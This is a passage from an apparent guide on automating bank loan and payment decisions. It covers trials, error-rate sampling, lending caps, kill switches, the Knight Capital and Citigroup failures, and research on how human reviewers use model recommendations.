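A high automation rate also doesn't mean that the loans are good. Upstart expects the personal loans it made in five of the 12 quarters from April 2023 to March 2026, including the first four, to earn investors less than the target return. Across all 12 quarters, it expects a return of about 10.8% a year, in line with the target, and it credits the recovery to more cautious underwriting, a steadier economy and better models. A lender that automates has to accept that by the time one quarter's loans look weak, the system will have made several more quarters' worth.

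### Evidence that a machine can decide better

The strongest evidence for automating loans comes from car finance. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studies an experiment that randomly assigned each of 140,000 applications to a person or an algorithm for underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. Without random assignment, the algorithm might have looked better only because it received easier applications.

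The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The second figure appears to be relative, so if 10% of the loans underwritten by people had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

According to the abstract of the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the algorithm did about equally well on low-risk, simple loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider at thresholds where someone in the process could gain from a decision that was bad for the lender. For example, a car dealer wants the sale to go through and may press an underwriter to stretch a limit.

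This finding complicates the case for tiered oversight, which usually gives simple cases to the machine and hard ones to people. In these results, automation improves decisions least in the simple cases, though it still saves labour. But even a complex car loan is a standard product, with thousands of similar loans to learn from. The finding therefore supports a wider automated tier for consumer credit but gives no reason to automate the £40 million company loan.

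The result has other limits:

- The algorithm also charged higher interest rates, so part of the lender's gain was the borrowers' loss.
- Profit per loan isn't total profit, because a lender can raise the first by making fewer loans.
- The experiment compared an algorithm with a human underwriting process, not with a review band in which officers read only the doubtful files.
- The working paper dates from 2020, and neither lending models nor underwriters' tools have stood still since.

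In conference slides on the study, Indarte (2021) also asked whether the result would hold for other lenders and products. A personal loan, for instance, is not secured by a car that the lender can repossess.

A second benefit may be fairer access to credit. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made US government-backed loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated financial technology lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose.

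Howell and colleagues give three reasons: automation made small loans cheap enough to process, let banks serve customers further away, and removed human bias from the decision. Banks chose when to automate, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The researchers considered several rival explanations, including differences in how firms applied and in their existing bank relationships, performance and fraud rates, and concluded that these could not fully account for the pattern.

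Lenders in the programme bore no credit risk, so they only had to decide whom to serve. Ordinary lenders also have to predict who will repay, and the prediction can itself produce a disparity. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's site, reports that automated systems that don't see an applicant's race still approve minority applicants for home loans less often, because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt. Such risk factors explain most of the difference in refusals. Factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly explain at least some of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points. Taking loan officers out of mortgage decisions could therefore close only a small part of the overall difference, because automation doesn't change applicants' finances.

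### A trial alongside staff

Studies of other lenders can justify a trial, but the bank must test whether its system works on its own customers. In a **shadow trial**, officers still decide every case while the system records what it would have decided, and none of its output reaches customers.

Officers shouldn't see the system's answer during the trial. If they do, some will follow it, and the agreement rate will rise without the system becoming more accurate. The bank should also decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would count as success. Otherwise a manager who wants the savings can extend a disappointing trial until it has a good month.

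The most useful files to review are those on which the system and the officers disagree. If they differ on 900 of 10,000 applications, a senior officer can read those 900 files in 180 hours, at 12 minutes each, without being told which answer was the system's. She should also read some files on which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

After a successful shadow trial, the bank can let the system decide a random share of the eligible cases and leave the rest with officers. This copies the design of the car-loan experiment on a small scale, and it tests things a shadow trial can't, such as whether fraudsters change their behaviour once they can get an instant answer. A very small share is safe but slow to produce data. At 5% of 5,500 eligible applications a month, the system would make 275 decisions, and the bank would need 11 months to collect 3,000.

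### What a clean sample proves

Suppose checkers examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, and the sample shows how far above is plausible. If the system gets a share p of all cases wrong, the chance that 3,000 random cases contain no error is:

(1 − p)^3,000

At p = 0.1% this comes to about 5%. A system with an error rate of 0.1% or more would produce a clean sample at most one time in twenty, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in a clean sample gives approximately the same upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the **rule of three**.

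The table gives the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

| Cases checked | No errors found | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

At £20 each, 3,000 checks cost the bank £60,000 and take 600 hours. Whether an error rate of up to 0.1% is acceptable depends on the number of decisions and the harm each mistake causes. That rate would produce at most five or six mistakes a month across 5,500 automatic approvals, but up to 1,000 a day across a million daily card payments. A thousand daily mistakes would be tolerable if each only declined a coffee purchase, but not if each froze a customer's account.

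The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

It also gives only one figure for all customers together. If applicants who have recently returned from abroad make up 1% of cases, the sample contains about 30 of them, and 30 clean files rule out only error rates above about 10% for that group. A bank that worries about a small group should sample it separately and more heavily. If the bank starts again after each error and stops at the first clean run of 3,000, it will eventually get one by luck.

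Most importantly, checking a sample only works if somebody knows the right answer. A checker can tell whether the system read a payslip correctly, matched the right person to a sanctions list or applied the bank's rule on minimum age. Whether a loan was a good decision is harder to check, because a default doesn't prove that approving it was a mistake. The bank expects two of every 100 borrowers with a 2% risk to default. The sample of 3,000 can therefore show that the system handles facts and rules correctly, but the bank has to test the system's predictions by comparing them with later repayments.

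### Refused applicants and the missing outcome

In lending, even that comparison leaves out the applicants the bank refused, because they have no loan to repay. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), which compares algorithms with the crowd of private investors who fund loans on peer-to-peer platforms, has the same limitation. The algorithms' portfolios earned better returns than the crowd's, but the algorithms could be trained only on loan requests that the crowd had already funded, because only those had a known outcome.

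A shadow trial has the same gap. Suppose that before automating anything, the bank ran a trial month with these results:

| | System would approve | System would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer approved** | 6,600, outcome known later | 400, outcome known later |
| **Officer refused** | 500, outcome never known | 2,500, outcome never known |

If 60 of the 400 borrowers whom only the officers approved default, their default rate is 15%, well above the 9.1% at which refusing becomes cheaper, so the system would have been right to refuse them as a group. The new loans under automation would go to the 500 applicants whom only the system would have approved, but the trial provides no evidence of how many of them would default. Those loans would earn the bank £90,000 at a default rate of 5% and lose it £240,000 at 20%.

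Officers' knowledge can make the gap worse. Suppose 1,000 freelancers apply for loans and 120 of them would default. Officers read their contracts and lend to 300 with long-term clients, nine of whom default. The bank's records show who is a freelancer but not what the contracts contained, so a model trained on those records would predict a 3% default rate for all freelancers. It would approve the other 700 too, although 111 of them, or 16%, would default. A calibration check on past loans wouldn't reveal the error, because the freelancers who got loans did default at 3%.

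The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the bank would probably refuse. Suppose it lends to 300 applicants with an estimated risk of 15%. If the estimate is right, 45 default at a cost of £180,000 and 255 repay and bring in £102,000, so the experiment costs £78,000. It would measure the default rate to within about four percentage points, enough to detect that the true rate was only 8% and the bank had been turning away profitable customers. Limiting these loans to £2,000 each would cut the cost by four-fifths, though people may default less often on a small loan than on the one they asked for. The bank should also exclude applicants whom a default would ruin.

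Upstart pays for information in a similar way. It keeps some loans on its own books to test its models for newer products. In June 2026, these research loans made up 51% of the loans it held, or roughly $540 million.

A cheaper method is to compare the results of lenient and strict loan officers. If the bank distributes files at random, both see similar applicants. Suppose the lenient officer lends to 750 of 1,000 applicants and 27 default, while the strict one lends to 650 of 1,000 and 15 default. The extra 100 loans brought 12 extra defaults, a rate of 12%, so those applicants were on average too risky. This works only if the two officers judge risk in much the same way and differ mainly in how much of it they accept. It also gives no information about applicants whom every officer refuses.

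None of these methods is as conclusive as a clean sample of payslips. This is partly why the bank's register keeps refusals in the review tier, and the same caution should apply to any plan to approve people officers used to turn down.

### Limits on amount and volume

Once the system acts alone, limits determine how much damage it can do before someone notices. A limit on each case, such as £10,000 for a personal loan, restricts the size of one mistake, while a limit on the total restricts the number of mistakes.

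The period a lending cap covers affects how much the bank can lose before the cap takes effect. The bank's 5,500 automatic approvals a month come to about 180 a day, or £1.1 million if the average loan is £6,000. Suppose it caps automatic lending at £1.6 million a day. A gang that submits 300 applications for £10,000 each just after midnight could get 160 approved before reaching the cap, and the bank would lose £640,000 if it lost £4,000 on each loan. An additional cap of £150,000 an hour would stop the gang after 15 loans, limiting the loss to £60,000.

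When the system reaches a cap, the remaining applications should go to officers. Refusing them would punish honest applicants for applying at the same time as a gang. A gang that sends only three applications a day would stay under both caps, so the bank still has to look for links between applications, such as shared phone numbers or employers that don't exist.

### Sampling afterwards and customer appeals

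Sampling before launch can't detect problems that start later, so the bank should keep checking a random sample of automated decisions every month. Reading 500 of the 5,500 approvals takes 100 hours, compared with 1,100 hours for all of them. Checkers should reach their own answer before they see the system's.

Suspicious files are worth reading, but separately from the random sample, because they contain more errors. If the bank mixes 100 of them into the sample, the error rate will seem to rise even if the system hasn't changed.

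Appeals provide a second check, and customers often have a legal right to them. For card payments, appeals take almost no effort, because the customer can correct the decision by replying to a text. The reply also gives the bank a labelled example for training its model.

Appeals reveal only the errors that customers notice and resent. A borrower who receives more credit than he can afford is unlikely to complain at the time, and a refused applicant may assume that the bank had a good reason. So a low number of appeals doesn't prove that a system is accurate. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. If staff reverse the decision in one appeal out of 50 for months, and then in one out of five, something has probably changed in the system or its data.

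An appeal must also be a fresh review of the case. Running the case through the same model again usually produces the same decision, and an officer who sees only the model's score has no basis for reaching a different one.

### Stopping the system and returning cases to people

A kill switch stops the system at once, so the bank has to decide beforehand how each type of decision will be handled while the system is off. Loan applications can wait in a queue, but card payments need an immediate answer. If the bank switches off its fraud model, it must either let every payment through or decline them all, unless it has a simple rule ready, such as allowing payments under £200 and declining larger ones from countries the customer has never visited. Staff should rehearse using the switch at least once before launch, so that they discover any side effects, such as disconnected cash machines, before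 an emergency.

The people on duty need authority to stop the system without asking permission. They also need to know to stop it before looking for the cause of a problem, because it will keep making wrong decisions while they look.

Many problems call for something milder than a full stop, such as returning the decision to the review tier while the owner investigates. The bank should write down the triggers in advance. These are illustrative:

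| Trigger | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in the monthly sample of 500 | Three or more | Officers review all approvals until the owner finds the cause |
| Share of applications approved in an hour | 15 points from the usual share | The system stops, and a manager on call investigates |
| Change of model, data supplier or loan limit | Any | The system goes back to deciding a random share of cases |
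| Group of customers absent from the original tests | 2% of applications | Officers decide that group's cases |
| Monthly sample not finished | Two weeks late | Automatic approval stops |

The threshold of three errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 500 will contain three or more errors in about 1.4% of months, or about one false alarm every six years. If the rate rises to 1%, the sample will reach the threshold in 88% of months. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the sample will reach it in fewer than half, so the bank should also add up its results over several months.

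The last trigger prevents a common problem, where staff skip the checks during a busy period and the system keeps running unmonitored. It makes the system's authority to decide alone depend on recent evidence rather than on an old trial.

Moving a decision out of the automated tier should be easier than moving it in. The owner can act alone to send approvals back to officers, but restoring automation should require a known cause, a fix and a fresh sample. This works only if the bank keeps enough trained staff to review the returned cases. Reviewing all 5,500 approvals would take about eight full-time people, and without them managers will find reasons not to send the cases back.

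### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an order router that nobody could stop in time. The fault was in ordinary program code, not an AI model, but Knight lacked controls that any automated decision needs. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

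The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The failure had built up over years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg.
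4. On 1 August, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers had got their shares.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also paid wrong prices.

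Knight had people on the loop. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

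The technology team then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because it left the old code on all eight servers, and further orders activated Power Peg on the other seven too. Knight had no written procedure for when staff should disconnect the router from the market.

A simple comparison of orders going in with orders coming out would have revealed the problem within seconds. The SEC named this check as an example of what was missing. The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

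Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the SEC's market-access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The rule, 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The EU's counterpart, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied to investment firms' algorithmic trading since January 2018 and is more specific in several places.

| Control | US market-access rule | EU algorithmic-trading rules |
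|---|---|---|
| Before an order goes out | Block orders over set credit or capital limits, orders of the wrong price or size, and duplicates | Block orders outside limits on price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages |
| Repeated orders | Covered by the check for duplicates | Disable the system after a set number of repeats until a designated employee restarts it |
| Monitoring | Review the controls regularly, at least once a year | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
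| Emergency stop | No explicit kill switch | Ability to cancel all outstanding orders immediately |
| Accountability | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | The firm assesses and validates its systems every year, and senior management approves the report |

Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate five months before the accident. Because of a drafting mistake, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he didn't notice.

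A bank can apply most of the EU's trading controls to other decisions. For example, the limit on repeats could stop an insurance claims system after its tenth payment to the same bank account, until an employee has checked the payments.

### Automated account approval at two brokers

Knight's router failed in under an hour, but automated checks on new customers can go wrong for years before anyone notices, because a fraudulent account looks like any other until somebody misuses it.

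In 2024 the broker Brex Treasury settled with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The firm agreed to pay $900,000 over claims that it relied too heavily on automated anti-money-laundering software (Price, 2024, *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealer $900K Over Lax AML Compliance*).

Brex Treasury had to identify the real owners of its business customers. According to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $900k fine on Brex Treasury*, its algorithm compared the details in an online application with identities held by several outside suppliers. If the algorithm rated the match sufficient, it then ran a series of fraud checks, which from early 2021 included a machine-learning model. FINRA found that the algorithm was not reasonably designed to meet the anti-money-laundering rules.

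Matching can establish that a person with that name, address and date of birth exists, but not that this person filled in the form. Someone with stolen details may match perfectly. Testing the algorithm only on honest applicants would never reveal this weakness, so a trial needs known fraud cases as well as a random sample.

FINRA's newer case involves an online broker whose checks did not keep up with its growth. The broker, which the law firm Willkie (2026) identifies as Stash, agreed in March 2026 to a $450,000 fine for failures between January 2019 and June 2023, according to Orrick's *FINRA fines firm $450K for alleged BSA/AML, customer identification deficiencies* (2026). FINRA alleged that the broker had approved some accounts without adequately checking customers' identities, National Law Review reports.

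When Stash's first check rejected an applicant or gave no clear result, the firm ran more automated checks that did not examine the reason for the problem, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention*. An applicant whose address looked false might pass because his phone number was real. A doubtful application should go either to a person or to a check that tests the specific doubt.

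The business was growing quickly, and FINRA judged its controls unsuited to the size and nature of its customer base, according to National Law Review. Automated alerts covered large or unusually frequent deposits and withdrawals. Willkie notes that staff had to review accounts manually to find other warning signs, and the firm had millions of accounts.

This kind of failure can happen without a faulty update or a sudden alarm, because the customers can change while the software stays the same. The bank therefore needs to compare each month's applicants with those in its original tests by age, income, region and how they found the bank. If it started advertising to people who had just moved to Britain, its clean sample of 3,000 would still be good evidence about its old customers, but officers would have to check a new sample before the system could approve the newcomers without review.

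## Reviewing the machine's recommendation

An officer's review costs the invented bank £20 a file. The bank benefits from the review only if the final decisions are better than the model's recommendations. Officers catch some wrong recommendations, but they also reverse some correct ones, so review can add more errors than it removes.

### The catch rate at which review breaks even

Suppose officers review 1,500 loans in a month, and 150 of the model's recommendations are wrong. If the officers reverse 3% of the 1,350 correct ones, they add about 40 new errors.

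| | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations missed | Correct recommendations reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Officers catch half | 75 | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Officers catch 27% | 40 | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Officers catch a tenth | 15 | 135 | 40 | 175 |

The review takes officers 300 hours and costs the bank £30,000. If they catch only a tenth of the machine's errors, the bank is worse off than with no review. It breaks even when they catch about 27%.

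The break-even rate rises as the model improves. If a better model got only 30 of the 1,500 loans wrong, officers who still reversed 3% of the correct recommendations would create 44 errors. Even if they caught all 30 wrong ones, the bank would end up with more errors than it would without the review. A bank that upgrades its model therefore has to test the review step again.

The table counts every error equally, but at this bank a bad approval costs £4,000 and a wrong refusal £400. Correcting 75 wrong refusals gains the bank £30,000, but eight additional bad approvals lose it £32,000, so officers could reduce the number of errors and still lose the bank money.

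### An experiment with discriminatory advice

Firms and lawmakers often rely on reviewers to stop a biased system from harming anyone. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

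1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the lending half of the study, each received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could return as much or as little as they liked, and returned 108 on average. For the hiring half, they added up numbers for five minutes.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
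3. That summer, each professional chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. A random 460 of them had no AI, 474 had a fair model's grades and 477 had a generic model's grades. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those without AI slightly favoured women, while those using the generic model, which favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

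Yet even when the model's overall grade for one applicant was two points better, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and as a group they earned no more than the professionals who had no model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a model's good advice and still let its bias affect their decisions.

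The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers whose pay depends only on results. In the lending half, the generic model was also the more accurate one on the data used to build it (92% against 85%), so professionals who corrected its bias could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. The experiment doesn't show what reviewers would do if their employer told them to look for unfair refusals and paid them for finding them.

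### Four studies of real lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment that gave some lenders more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network recommends a credit limit for each customer. In December 2018, a random half got a slider to move the limit up or down based on their own knowledge.

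Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among the lenders with the slider than among the others. A default here meant that a bill became overdue, which is much less serious than a borrower never repaying. The lenders with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' average credit score rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

The experiment compared more discretion with less, so it did not test the effect of having review at all. Before it began, the average lender already departed from the recommended limit by 62%. Two months is also a short time in lending, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board.

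Officers at a Chinese lender did less well. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. The company let its model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then hired loan officers because a cap on interest rates had led the model to refuse too many applicants. Each officer reads the model's report, talks to the applicant and the sales employee online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

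Chen and colleagues compared the profit on about 18,500 loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit on the model's terms. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's terms would have, by 0.5% of the sum lent. The median difference was close to zero, and officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, but a small number of very bad decisions pulled down the average. The worst cost more than 27% of the loan, while the best gained about 11%.

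These figures don't show whether the officers were worth hiring. The sample contains only approved loans, so it leaves out every bad loan that an officer stopped. The model had also recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. For those, the main estimate assumes that the company would have lent on the model's suggested terms, when it would have made no loan.

Two other studies are more favourable to reviewers. *Second Opinions* uses data from the American online lender LendingClub, which randomly selects some borrowers for a check by an employee. Reviewers charged these borrowers higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' changes also predicted defaults better than the model's rating alone, so they had found risks that the model missed. However, the reviewed borrowers paid more as a result, and the study does not cover refused applicants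 whom a reviewer might have approved.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment on loan evaluation in which only some evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu described the results in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), but gave no effect sizes. Evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. They approved good borrowers who would otherwise have been refused, without significantly increasing risky approvals. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

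### Why reviewers help in some places and not in others

Reviewers can improve on a model most easily when they have information that the model lacks. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For companies with public accounts or an online presence, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more value when their written comments covered matters such as a borrower's standing with suppliers, support from family or the story behind a lawsuit. In the European experiment, the researchers gave the professionals the same facts as the generic model, so the professionals could contribute little except their own preferences.

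Incentives can cancel this advantage. The Chinese officers did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower or the sales employee, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Each of these factors lowered profit by roughly 0.6 to 1.1% of the loan, which would be £38 to £63 on the invented bank's average loan of £6,000. When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, the trade creditors with the slider also took on worse risks. Their orders rose by 68% more than the other group's, so some may have accepted the risk deliberately to win sales.

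Workload and difficulty also affect how much value a reviewer adds. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less at peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner. The loss was about 0.2 to 0.4% of the sum lent, or £15 to £22 on a £6,000 loan. That is about the cost of the invented bank's review, though a Chinese business loan is an imperfect guide to a British personal one. The loss was larger, at 0.7 to 1.4%, when the borrower also owed money to other lenders or the officer didn't know the borrower's industry.

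Like the car-loan experiment, that last result suggests that a case's difficulty alone isn't a good reason to give it to a person. If a café owner has thin records, a loan officer can help if she can call him and ask about his lease. She'll probably do worse than the model on an applicant with nine credit accounts in perfect order.

A good AI can also make its reviewers worse at their job. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this formally. As the AI becomes more accurate, people have less reason to make an effort, so a firm may get better combined results from a weaker AI that keeps them attentive. No bank would weaken its credit model to keep reviewers alert, but it should expect them to catch a smaller share of the model's errors after an upgrade.

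### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets, wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The trader made the mistake and the system issued the warnings, the reverse of a loan review. But like a loan officer, the trader had to read the screen and decide whether to go ahead.

According to the penalty notice from the FCA (2024), the trader had filled in the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value. At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages in a single list. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader didn't notice the mistake and overrode all the warnings that could be overridden.

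Two blocks that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the order. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion in total, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, according to the FCA's announcement of the fine. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares that Citigroup had not meant to sell.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and criticised "poor design" and "ineffective" real-time monitoring, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists breaches of its rules on skill and care, risk management, organisation and algorithmic trading.

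Hardly anyone reads 711 messages before a sale, so it would be wrong to simply blame a careless trader. If the system had asked for the intended value separately, it could have shown a one-line warning that the order was more than 7,000 times the intended size, which would have been harder to miss. The two controls that didn't depend on anyone's attention were the firm's most useful.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

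The Citigroup case suggests separating facts that should stop a loan from facts that an officer should weigh. If the applicant is under 18 or the sum exceeds the bank's limit, the system should refuse to continue, whatever the officer clicks. It should show the few remaining warnings in order of importance. Hard blocks also stop legitimate exceptions, so someone senior has to be available to deal with those.

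The officer should also see the main reasons for the recommendation. Wang and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for this. Lu told ASU News that the useful overrides came when evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another or didn't fit the case. For example, the reasons might include "stable income" in an applicant's favour and "recent change of employer" against her. An officer who sees both reasons, and not just a score of 12%, knows to check her employment contract.

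Giving officers the model's reasons isn't enough. The European professionals saw a grade for every characteristic, including gender and nationality, and still passed on the generic model's bias. The bank should also give officers a guide to using those reasons, covering which facts the model often misreads, which kinds of applicant it has little data on, and which reasons are never acceptable for a refusal. Writing the guide takes a few days, and someone has to revise it whenever the model changes.

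For a decision by an AI agent, the screen must also show what will happen after approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for showing the reviewer the consequences of the action and the specific resource it will affect. For example, the screen should say "Send £300 from the refunds account to the card ending 4417" rather than "Approve step 4?", so that the employee has something to check.

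### Giving her something the model lacks

If officers help mainly through information the model lacks, the review must give them a way to get it. The Chinese lender does this with its half-hour meeting. At the invented bank, a half-hour call for each of the 1,500 files would take 750 hours a month and cost £75,000. Calling only the 200 applicants with the thinnest records would cost £10,000.

An officer who talks with an applicant about family and neighbourhood can use the information to predict repayment or simply to lend to people like herself. In the European experiment, German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The bank can reduce the risk of favouritism by giving officers a short list of questions about gaps in the file and by comparing overrides across groups of applicants.

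### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation to refuse before reviewing the file may look mainly for reasons to refuse. If she has to record her own view first, the recommendation can't influence it. The lending studies above don't compare officers who judge first with officers who see the recommendation first, so the case for judging first rests on this reasoning rather than on a measured effect.

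The cost is easier to estimate. If forming and recording a first view takes four more minutes, doing it on every file would add 100 hours and £10,000 a month. The bank could instead hide the recommendation at first on a random 300 files, for £2,000. It could also use those files to measure how the recommendation affects officers. If officers change their minds on 40 of the 300 after seeing it, and a senior colleague who rereads the files finds that 30 of the changes were improvements, the model is helping its reviewers. If most of the changes were for the worse, the bank should hide the recommendation on every file.

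People who commit to an answer before seeing the model's recommendation can be reluctant to give it up, even when the model is right. The trial would also reveal this drawback.

### Time, authority and pay

The bank should limit how many files an officer reads in a day, not how many minutes she spends on each one. At 12 minutes a file, she can read 35 in seven hours. If 60 are waiting, the other 25 should wait until the next day or go to a colleague. Requiring a minimum time on the screen achieves much less, because an officer can leave a file open while she answers email. Chen and colleagues' results on peak hours and the half-hour before dinner also suggest scheduling the hard files for quieter parts of the day. Some applicants will wait longer for an answer, and some of them will go to another lender.

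Requiring a manager's signature for every override would weaken the officer's authority, but a second signature can be worthwhile where a wrong override is expensive. At the hypothetical bank, approving a loan against the model's recommendation risks £4,000, while refusing one against its recommendation risks only £400, so a £20 second review may pay for itself when the officer overrides the model to approve a loan.

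Officers' pay deserves as much attention as their formal authority. On 1 July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly including the default rate on officers' loans in their performance reviews. Afterwards, officers' private knowledge added more to profit, and personal ties and Friday targets did less harm. Pressure from lagging behind colleagues did not ease, and fatigue and difficult cases did more damage, perhaps because officers had more to think about. Default rates also take months to emerge, and reviewing officers on them can make them too cautious. A bank that adopts this policy should also count the good applicants it wrongly refuses, as far as it can identify them.

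### Reasons and rotation

Asking for a reason on every override gives the bank a record it can learn from. A specific reason, such as "Model counted a one-off bonus as salary", lets the bank look for the same mistake in other files and correct the model, while a vague one, such as "Officer judgement", does not. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 asked firms to review overrides and near misses periodically and to strengthen their oversight in response.

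If only overrides need a reason, officers can clear their queue fastest by agreeing with the machine. The bank can instead ask for one sentence on every file, naming the fact that mattered most. At a minute per file, this takes 25 hours a month and costs £2,500. Officers will eventually start pasting in stock phrases, which is a useful warning that they may no longer be reviewing each file carefully.

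The evidence on rotating reviewers is indirect and mixed. Hsu and colleagues note that the effect of human approval varies with familiarity and time, which is a reason to move people before the work becomes routine. The Chinese officers' ties to particular sales employees were costly, so there is also reason to change who works with whom. But the same officers did worse in industries they didn't know. The bank should therefore keep its specialist in self-employed applicants on those files and rotate her between reviewing, handling appeals and checking samples of automatic approvals. It should assign files at random among officers with the right knowledge, so that no salesperson can choose a friendly reviewer.

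### Signs that nobody is really reading

**Reflexive approval** means approving recommendations routinely, without examining them. It leaves traces in the records, but each one has an innocent explanation too.

| Measure | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Many files approved within a minute, even complicated ones | Some files contain one obvious, decisive fact |
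| Edits | Officers never change the amount or the terms | The model sets them well |
| Rejections | Officers reject almost nothing | The model is rarely wrong |
| Written reasons | The same phrase on hundreds of files | Many files really are alike |
| Time of day | Approvals speed up before lunch and on Fridays | Easier files arrive at those times |

An average review time can hide rushed reviews. If officers spend one minute on 60% of files and about 28 minutes on the rest, the average is still 12 minutes. The bank should look at the full range of review times, separately for easy and difficult files.

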